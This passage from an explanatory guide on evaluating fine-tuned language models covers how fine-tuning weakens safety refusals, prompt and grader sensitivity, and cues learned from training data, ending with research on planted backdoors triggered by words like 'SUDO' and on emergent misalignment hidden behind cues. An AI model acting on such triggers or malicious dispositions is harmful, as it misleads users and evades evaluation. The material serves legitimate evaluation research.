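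If pet questions made up 4% of use, the classifier's accuracy would rise only to 52%, which the same test could easily miss. A better way to find such a small shift is to look at individual prompts, starting with those least similar to anything in the test set. A detected shift may also be harmless, for example if the website has begun adding a policy number to every message. No test on prompts alone can detect a changed deadline, because customers ask about it in the same words as before. If a developer has logs, replaying real conversations measures more directly how a shift affects failures.

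### How fine-tuning changes behaviour in other domains

Fine-tuning can also create a gap between the test and real use, because it can change $p(x)$ on prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the test set. The insurer's base model had learned to refuse requests such as help with writing malware. None of the 20,000 support tickets contains such a request, so the insurer's test doesn't show whether the assistant still refuses them. Results that the base model's developer published before the fine-tuning may no longer apply.

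In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data could make models of that time respond worse to harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a small test of refusals on other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

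An insurer's data are narrow, unlike the broad Alpaca and Dolly datasets, but training on narrow data can also weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did.

A single fine-tuning run doesn't give a very stable measure of how much safety a model loses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on either Dolly or an equally large part of Alpaca (14,624 examples each). They trained each combination with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and tested every saved version on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The fine-tuned models always fulfilled substantially more of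 the requests than the originals had, but the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them, depending on the seed. This was the widest spread in the study, and some of it came from random sampling of the replies. When they tested the same model repeatedly, the results also varied more after fine-tuning than before.

Fraser and her coauthors then tested whether the damage came from the new content or from the training procedure itself. They had the original Llama model answer the questions in both datasets and fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. It fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it was slightly safer than the original model after one epoch and only slightly less safe after more training. This suggests that new content matters more than the training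 procedure, at least for this model. If so, the insurer has reason to be wary, since its tickets contain products and phrasing that were not in the base model's training data.

These models may have had little refusal training before they were fine-tuned. The paper calls them instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to repositories without "Instruct" in their names, and such versions usually have little or no refusal training. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it then fulfilled a smaller share of requests. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

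A fine-tuned model can become much less safe while its scores on general capability tests change little. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The share of unsafe replies to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%, and the score on BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, rose from 83.7% to 86.2%. The same fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

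Reweighting would not reveal this failure either, because harmful requests, like the prompts in Polish, are too rare to change an average noticeably. If one in 10,000 of the insurer's prompts were harmful and the Llama figures applied, the model would give about 39 more unsafe replies a day, but $R$ would rise by only 0.004 percentage points. Refusals therefore need their own test set and limit.

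### Reasoning models and images

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before they answer were less safe in their comparisons, although many developers expect them to be safer. They tested OLMo 3, an open model whose makers released versions from each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the base model's final answers were unsafe, against 3.9% for the finished Instruct version and 7.6% for the finished Think version, which reasons at length. Both kinds of training made the model much safer, but the Instruct version had been at 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, so a test at that stage would have slightly overstated the finished model's safety. The Instruct and Think versions had different training data and objectives, so we can't attribute the gap between them to reasoning alone.

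Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison, because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes that Latif and colleagues tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase, for the 8-billion-parameter model, was not quite statistically significant. If an insurer tests the model with reasoning off and releases it with reasoning on, the test conditions differ from real use even if the prompts are the same.

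Their study also shows how a grader can mistake a failure to answer for a refusal. VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, gave no final answer to more than a third of the prompts in AILuminate, another benchmark of harmful requests. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered this rate to 11.7%.

The test also has to cover the kinds of input the model accepts. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, which takes both text and images, on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. An automatic judge then scored the model's misaligned behaviour at 70.7 out of 100 on unrelated questions about images, but only 41.2 on text-only questions. With the smallest set of added weights, the text-only score was 1.2, close to that of a model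 that had not been fine-tuned, while the image questions already showed clear damage. The training data were openly harmful, so the experiment is no evidence about support tickets, but it shows how much the choice of test matters.

Gulati and Raval scored the worst of three replies to each prompt, so these figures are not failure rates. The two sets of questions also differed in content, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if the insurer's assistant accepts photographs of damaged kitchens, a text-only test is not enough.

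### Whether poor training settings are to blame

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that badly chosen training settings cause most of the safety loss from fine-tuning, and that developers can largely avoid it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly in the standard way, 15.96% of its replies to harmful prompts were unsafe. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches that contribute to each update. The best combination cut unsafe replies to 4.62% and raised the model's instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. Some datasets did no harm to begin with. After training on samples from another dataset, ORCA, unsafe replies stayed below 0.2%.

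Their explanation is that the model refuses reliably only within a fairly small region of possible weights, and that large, unsteady updates push the weights out of that region. To check this, they added random noise to the weights. Refusals disappeared at a noise level that left the model nearly as useful as before.

Other results support Kim and his coauthors. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Guo and colleagues report that training on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe replies from 6.2% to 75.4%, but they trained all the weights for five epochs at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which Kim and his coauthors consider too high. The MMLU score dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% in the same run, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. Training on the same number of examples with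 LoRA lowered the rate of unsafe replies to 2.4%.

Better training settings reduce unsafe replies but don't eliminate them. Qi and colleagues measured rates of 12% to 19% for Llama-2 using the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. In Kim's experiments, the best settings for Alpaca still left 8.08% of replies unsafe. After training on Dolly with tuned settings, the rate on a standard set of harmful requests was 13.27% for a Qwen model and 18.27% for a Phi model, though both rates were far higher without those settings. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, tuned settings lowered Llama's rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. They also lowered its score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be a greater readiness to refuse anything.

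Researchers also disagree on theoretical grounds about whether some loss is unavoidable. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that the updates that improve task performance and those that preserve safety change the weights in conflicting directions. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits on how much safety and capability a model can have together, which depend partly on how similar the datasets are. Guo and colleagues tested the role of conflict by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Unsafe replies still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so conflict seems to worsen the damage but not to be necessary for it.

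Huang and colleagues offer a different account, based on their alignment score, the probability that a reply is acceptable. In its simplest form, a step of supervised fine-tuning changes the score at one token in proportion to

$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[-\pi^+\sum_i a_i^2+\pi^-\sum_i b_i^2+\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,q_i\Big].$$

$\pi^+$ is the probability that the reply is acceptable, and $\pi^-=1-\pi^+$. The model gives token $i$ probability $a_i$ in acceptable replies and $b_i$ in unacceptable ones, and $q_i$ is the token's frequency at that point in the training data. The first term is always negative, and it is largest in magnitude when acceptable replies all begin alike, as refusals tend to. For a model that refuses 95% of the time with the same first word, it is −0.95. If the support tickets in the training data never begin with that word, they don't offset this term. The simple form treats all prompts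 as equally related, although a question about a burst pipe has little to do with a request for malware, so it explains the direction of the change better than its size.

Overall, the evidence suggests that how much a model's refusals weaken depends in large part on the training settings, but a developer can't tell from the settings alone whether a particular model has lost its refusals. Kim and his coauthors found good settings by trial and error, and they needed a safety test after each trial to see whether it had worked. The insurer should choose a moderate learning rate and still test the baseline and candidate models on the same harmful requests.

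If the candidate does worse, repairing it may take little work. Guo and colleagues found that the damaged Llama model still represented the signal to refuse internally, but its last layers no longer used it. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. After the 100-example run, further training on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe replies down to 0%. But when Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unsafe replies fell only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The insurer has to test any repaired model again, on its ordinary tickets as well as on harmful requests.

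## Sensitivity to the wording and format of a prompt

The customer who typed "pipe burst water everywhere am i covered" never learned of the 48-hour deadline. Correcting the mix of prompts does not help with this failure, because the archive already contained the question in another wording. To find such failures, a tester has to ask the model the same question in several ways and compare the replies.

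A model can be sensitive to changes in a prompt's wording or format. Wording includes word choice, length and spelling. Format includes punctuation, line breaks, capital letters and whether answer options are labeled with letters or numbers.

### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose the insurer takes 200 of its harder questions and rewrites each in five styles that customers use. It puts all 1,000 prompts to the baseline and candidate models. These invented scores give the share of correct replies:

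| Style | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 94% | 98% |
| Keywords only | 93% | 97% |
| Lower case with typing errors | 92% | 97% |
| Long letter | 91% | 98% |
| Text pasted from a web form | 90% | 85% |
| **Mean** | 92% | 95% |
| **Range** | 4 points | 13 points |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.6 points | 5.6 points |

If $A_k$ is the score with style $k$, $K$ the number of styles and $\bar A$ the mean, then

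$$\text{range}=\max_k A_k-\min_k A_k,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k-\bar A)^2}.$$

The candidate's range is $98-85=13$ points and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(3^2+2^2+2^2+3^2+10^2)/4}\approx 5.6$ points. The candidate beats the baseline by three points on average, but customers who paste from the web form get a wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the baseline.

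The range depends on only two of the scores, and it can grow but not shrink as the tester adds styles. Sampling noise also inflates it. If ten styles all had a true score of 95% and the insurer tested each on its own 200 questions, the best and worst scores would still differ by almost 5 points on average. The standard deviation is more stable but can hide a single bad style. If nineteen styles scored 97% and one scored 85%, the standard deviation would be only 2.7 points.

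The range and standard deviation both compare total scores, so they miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly in each of two prompt styles, but the 20 questions it fails in one style are all different from the 20 it fails in the other. Both measures are zero, yet for 40 of the questions, whether the customer gets a correct answer depends on the prompt style.

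Scores also ignore what the wrong answers were. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording looks just like one that gives a new wrong answer each time, as Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out. Their index uses the probabilities that the model gives to whole replies. For $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with the same intent, the model generates replies $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and reply $y_j$ has $L_j$ tokens. The sensitivity on this set of prompts is

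$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\log P_M(y_j\mid x_j)-\log P_M(y_j\mid x_i)\big|}{L_j}.$$

Each term compares the probability of a reply given the prompt that produced it with its probability given one of the other wordings. Dividing by $L_j$ keeps long replies from dominating. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over many sets of prompts.

For example, the insurer's assistant answers "No" to two wordings of a question about flood cover, giving "No" a probability of 99% after the first and 55% after the second. If each reply is a single token, $\psi=\ln(0.99/0.55)\approx 0.59$. Under greedy decoding, both wordings get the same answer, and an accuracy test finds no difference. At a temperature of 1, 45% of the customers who use the second wording would get a reply that doesn't begin with "No".

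POSIX doesn't measure correctness, so a model that is always wrong in the same way, with the same confidence, scores zero, the best possible score. The score can also rise for harmless reasons. For example, the responses "You have two days" and "Report it within 48 hours" mean the same, but the model may assign each a much higher probability after one wording of the prompt than after the other. Computing POSIX also requires token probabilities, which a model behind a commercial interface may not provide.

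Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Changes to the template had by far the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended requests. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity. Because the insurer's customers write open-ended requests, the insurer should probably put more effort into testing paraphrases than punctuation.

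### FormatSpread

Testing hundreds of formats on a full test set is expensive. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a program called FormatSpread that estimates the range at a fraction of the cost:

1. A grammar describes the original format. In "Passage: … || Answer: …", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (a colon and a space) and a slot for text, and the two bars join the fields.
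2. The program generates equivalent formats by changing the separators, spacing, capital letters and style of numbering. It keeps the descriptors themselves, so that the meaning stays the same, and draws a random sample of formats, for instance 320.
3. It searches for the best format with half of its budget. For each format $i$, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's unknown accuracy. After $S_i$ correct answers in $N_i$ tries, this is $\text{Beta}(\alpha_i+S_i,\ \beta_i+N_i-S_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express what the tester expected beforehand. The program draws one random value from each distribution, tries the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples, and updates that format's counts.
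4. It searches for the worst format with the other half, picking the lowest draw each time and reusing the results it already has.
5. It reports the best score, the worst score and the difference between them.

Steps 3 and 4 use Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines without wasting coins on bad ones. The method gives more trials to formats that look extreme and soon stops testing mediocre ones. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, it came within 1 percentage point of the true range, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4 points.

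On 53 classification tasks, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy varied by a median of 7.5 points across only ten random prompt formats per task. The largest range was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points across 320 formats and a maximum of 56. The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. If Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in another.

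A format that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so no single list of good formats would suit every model. Making small improvements one at a time didn't reliably lead to a good format either. Two successive small changes to a format moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of cases, as often as expected by chance.

These results come from 2023 models given one or five worked examples in the prompt, so they are poor estimates for a current assistant, although the search method doesn't depend on the model. Sclar and colleagues accept that someone building a product can pick one format that works well. The insurer can do that for its own template, but it can't control how customers write.

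### What fine-tuning does to sensitivity

A model fine-tuned with a single instruction might learn the task, or it might learn to respond to that particular instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this on a search task in which the model judges whether a passage is "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" to a query. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using one instruction per run and repeating each run with three random seeds, then tested every model with ten other wordings of the instruction.

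The score was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. The table gives the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings, with the mean score in brackets.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 (0.375) | 0.0265 (0.524) | 0.0299 (0.502) |
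| 4 billion | 0.0332 (0.638) | 0.0143 (0.724) | 0.0152 (0.710) |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 (0.710) | 0.0086 (0.741) | 0.0189 (0.729) |

At the two smaller model sizes, fine-tuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71% with either instruction. At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell by 31% after training with the short instruction and rose by 50% after training with the detailed one. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them was (0.0103, 95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it had the same sign for all three seeds. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same difference. The short instruction may have been unusually good. The instructions also differed in both length and detail, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

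The mean score rose in every case, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have missed the difference. After training with the detailed instruction, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 0.020 on average, but its score with the plain wording "Does the passage answer the query?" fell from 0.702 to 0.690. That drop is within the variation between seeds, but the model clearly did not improve with this wording as much as it did on average.

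Gemma-2-9B showed a difference between the instructions in the same direction, but it was smaller and could be chance. Mistral-7B showed no difference. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) supports Choi's findings for smaller models. It trained models with a single template to produce random samples from a stated distribution, then reworded the prompts. All 12 fine-tuned models varied less across the versions of the prompts than their base models did.

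Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that training on one fixed prompt makes a model depend on that prompt and fail on others. Their remedy is to vary the prompt during training:

1. Ten language models write several hundred prompts for the task, some after seeing good examples and some without any. The developer sets aside 50 for testing and keeps 400 for training.
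2. Training begins with a random prompt from the 400, which the program combines with each training example.
3. After a fixed number of steps, such as four, the program draws another prompt and continues. The examples and their correct answers stay the same.

Since the wording changes but the correct answers don't, the model gains little from relying on any one wording. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in this way on reasoning and reading tasks and tested it on the 50 unseen prompts. Average accuracy was 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across prompts. (The paper's headline table gives 1.57, but that table mixes training settings, and its columns average 1.22.) Training with a single human-written prompt gave an average accuracy of 81.9% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About ten good training prompts usually gave most of the benefit.

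Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper uses for comparison. Choi compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, while Wei and colleagues mainly compare training on one prompt with training on many. In their results, the untuned Llama model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, higher than that of any fine-tuned version. Training on one prompt reduced it by 43%, and training on many prompts reduced it by 84%. So both papers found that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive, though Wei and colleagues found that it leaves much room for improvement.

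A model can also favour its training prompt and still become more consistent across others. In a second experiment, Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a search, then tested it with ten wordings of the instruction, this time including the one used in training. Accuracy with the training instruction rose from 64.8% to 70.3%, while the average gain over all ten wordings was 1.6 points. The published scores imply that the standard deviation across the other nine wordings fell from about 1.2 to 0.8 points, but it rose to 1.5 after training with a different instruction.

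The two papers remain hard to reconcile for models with about 8 billion parameters. One-prompt training made Llama-3-8B far less sensitive but had no reliable effect on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had less room to improve because it was already stable, but that can't fully explain the difference, since Mistral-7B started out more sensitive than Qwen3-8B and also barely changed.

General instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow many kinds of requests, can make it more sensitive to wording. Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that all four tuned versions were more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests. For Llama-2-7B, the sensitivity index rose from 0.25 to 0.66. The same group later found that conventional fine-tuning also made Llama-3-8B more sensitive. Part of the increase in the index may only mean that tuned models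 put more probability on their preferred phrasing. Still, the insurer's assistant writes whole replies, so these experiments are closer to its case than Choi's, in which the model chose between two labels.

The insurer's tickets already contain thousands of customers' wordings, much as PAFT would recommend. But the model could still come to depend on the system prompt if it is the same in every training example. The insurer also can't rely on published advice about which template to train with. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best single training template was the same for different models on only about 30% of datasets, and choosing a template at random gave the most stable results.

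The training prompt could also affect tasks that the insurer isn't training for. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) tests this by training a model on one task, then training 21 copies of it on a second task, each with a different but equivalent prompt. It then tests every copy on both tasks and on a third that wasn't used in training. An insurer that compares two training prompts should also check earlier skills, such as refusing harmful requests.

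### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Suppose the insurer's grader is a program that looks for the words "48 hours". The assistant writes "48 hours" to customers who write formally, but often writes "two days" to customers who write casually. The program marks "two days" as wrong, so the model looks sensitive to phrasing even though both groups got the right deadline.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research arose in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared older scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the older method compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores what the model would have written.

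On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program graded the answers, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a language model graded them. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result. The problem was therefore rigid matching, which a well-written program can avoid.

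This is good evidence that average accuracy depends less on format than the 2023 results suggested. Sclar and colleagues had themselves found that the effect of format depended on the scoring method. With strict text matching, 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they ranked the answers by probability.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable even when its answers to some questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got answers that were all right or all wrong. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Gemma-2's answers to 7 of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions changed between right and wrong, although its average accuracy hardly moved. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't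 explain these changes. Hua and colleagues read the same figures as high agreement, which is reasonable for ranking models, but the insurer needs to know whether an individual customer gets the right answer.

Even with better matching, the result can depend on how sensitivity is measured. In the product search experiment, Choi scored Qwen3-8B both by reading the label it wrote and by comparing the probabilities of the two possible labels. By the first method, sensitivity rose after fine-tuning, from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 depending on the training instruction. By the second, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label in 99.83% of cases, so unreadable replies don't explain the disagreement. These differences are small and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them, but they are still a reason to use one scoring method for both baseline and candidate, preferably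 one that grades the text customers will see.

A language model used as a grader can be sensitive to its own instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 such graders 880 items with human labels. Each grader judged an item under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also judged the item again under an unchanged instruction, because a grader may contradict itself even then. The researchers subtracted its agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings:

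$$\Delta=\text{agreement across wordings}-\text{agreement on repetition}.$$

A value of −0.05 means that rewording changed the verdict on about 5 more items in 100 than repetition did. The averages were:

| Grader's task | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −0.034 |

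Several graders came from the same companies, so the researchers didn't count them as independent evidence. After this correction, only the effects on coherence and truth were reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest change they considered important in practice. Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the scale to high or low, the average effect shrank to −0.074. A yes-or-no question about each kind of failure is therefore safer than a rating.

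These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings, because they kept the grader's instructions the same for all 12 templates. They also got similar results with a second grader, and human labels agreed closely with the first grader's verdicts. But replacing a rigid program with a language model adds a source of error, which the insurer has to measure. A grader that changes 5 verdicts in 100 could easily hide a 1-point difference between two wordings.

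### Building and using a paraphrase set

A test of sensitivity is only as good as its paraphrases. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template asked the opposite question. That made every grader look less consistent than it was. The insurer can reduce such mistakes with the following procedure:

1. **Choose the questions.** Take about 200 from different slices, including those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Leave out questions that the model saw in training.
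2. **Write the variants.** Look at how real customers phrase similar questions, then have a language model write more versions in those styles. Keep paraphrases, spelling errors and format changes in separate groups, since a model may handle one group well and another badly.
3. **Check the meaning.** Give each version to two employees who haven't seen the others or the model's replies, and ask them for the correct answer. Drop or rewrite any version whose answer differs. "Does my policy cover a burst pipe?" and "Will you pay for my burst pipe?" look equivalent, but the second also depends on the excess and on whether the customer has paid the premium. Remove near-duplicates as well, because they make the model look steadier than it is.
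4. **Fix the set.** Finish the checks before running either model, as Choi did with his instructions. If the developers drop awkward wordings after seeing the scores, the result will be too favourable.
5. **Run both models.** Use the same variants and the same settings as in deployment. Also send each original wording a second time, unchanged. If replies differ almost as much on repetition as they do across wordings, most of the apparent sensitivity is random variation.
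6. **Check the grader.** Keep its instructions fixed and don't tell it which style it is grading. Have people grade a sample from every style, and run the grader again on part of the test with a reworded instruction.
7. **Report the mean, the spread and the worst case.** Give the range and the standard deviation with the number of variants, then name the worst style and its score. Add the share of questions that the model gets right in some styles and wrong in others.

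As with the storm claims, the insurer should weight the mean by how often customers use each style. If 60% of customers wrote in full sentences and 10% used each of the other four styles, the candidate in the invented table would score 96.5% instead of 95%. The weighted mean makes the problem with the web form harder to see, so the report should still name the worst style.

The worst style, like the worst cluster in a search for slices, may have scored low partly by chance. The insurer can use half of its questions to identify the worst style and the other half to measure it again. If the model still scores around 85% on text from the web form, the developers should first check how the form arranges the text, because changing the form may be easier than retraining the model.

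## Failures switched on by cues from the training data

The candidate's poor score on text pasted from the web form could come from ordinary sensitivity to layout or from the ticket archive. If most archived tickets in that layout date from a month when the claims team was short of staff and sent one-line replies, the model may have learned to answer briefly whenever a message has that layout, even if the customer needs more. The layout would then be a cue, meaning a feature of a prompt that resembles some of the training data and switches on behaviour the model learned there.

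### How a cue forms

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from batches, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or correcting false claims. But each batch also has its own phrasing and format. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to tie the behaviour to these surface features. Much of their evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of the uses in a single set of coding exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses formal words like "elucidate".

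Learning such a link lowers the training loss. In Tülu 3's data, 93% of the maths problems set out in two numbered parts have an answer that ends with a phrase expressing hope that it is correct. The loss on that phrase is lowest if the model gives it a probability of 93% after such a problem. The loss is the same whether the model ties the phrase to the numbering, the mathematics or both, because the two always occur together in that batch. When Murray and colleagues trained a model on the same problems with the phrase deleted, the model never used it.

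A small batch of training examples can cause this kind of failure. About 250 of Tülu 3's examples correct a false premise in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true inventions. Either change reduced the false denials, which is good evidence that the batch caused them. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

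Testing with paraphrases, as for ordinary prompt sensitivity, can miss failures triggered by a cue. Paraphrases keep the meaning of a question fixed, but a cue may be a topic or a line of unrelated text. A cue can also survive rewording, so every paraphrase fails in the same way and the model looks consistent. Without the training data, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a cue or from ordinary prompt sensitivity. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern across 60 such variants, and Claude's training data are not public.

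A backdoor works in a similar way, except that somebody plants it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and had malicious answers. They also trained the models on the same 500 questions without the trigger, paired with good answers. The models behaved normally without the trigger, but their malice scores rose sharply when it appeared. Someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can use paired examples to teach the model to limit the behaviour to prompts that contain it. Nobody does this for an accidental cue, so the cue may set off the behaviour far outside the batch of training data it came from.

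### Misaligned answers behind a cue

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on many subjects. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only hide it behind a cue. They first tried diluting the bad examples with good ones, using recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets containing 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes, then asked eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in a plain version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. They sampled 100 answers per question at a temperature of 1. A second model scored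 the answers for alignment with human values from 0 to 100, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

The table shows three of the questions for GPT-4o with 20% fish recipes.

| Subject of the question | Plain version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. It would have passed an ordinary evaluation. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers were less confined to prompts with the cue. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions at any mix, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even with 10% fish recipes.

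The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the eight original questions with no system prompt and with one that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the system prompt raised the share of misaligned answers to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without it, the rates never exceeded 0.4% and 2.1% in mixes with up to 90% insecure code. The system prompt contains no harmful request, and GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it before fine-tuning.

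When the cue was present, cutting the insecure code from 90% of GPT-4o's training data to 20% lowered the rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%. On some questions the rate was higher with a moderate share of insecure code than with a high one, so the average over eight questions again hid part of the problem. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though by less, so the cue did not have to match the training format exactly. For DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mix that included bad security advice, the cue was to ask for an explanation suited to a complete beginner, a request that real customers also make.

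To explain how recipes could affect what a model says about boredom, Su and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a general disposition, which they call character, and that a prompt can activate it or leave it dormant. In their experiments, models trained on malicious answers became broadly malicious but kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models trained on wrong but not malicious advice lost some knowledge and showed almost no malice, although the scoring counted only clear intent to harm and illegal or plainly unethical advice. The trigger also shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with malice, and larger shifts went with more malicious replies. These measurements are correlational, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

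### Later training and inoculation prompts

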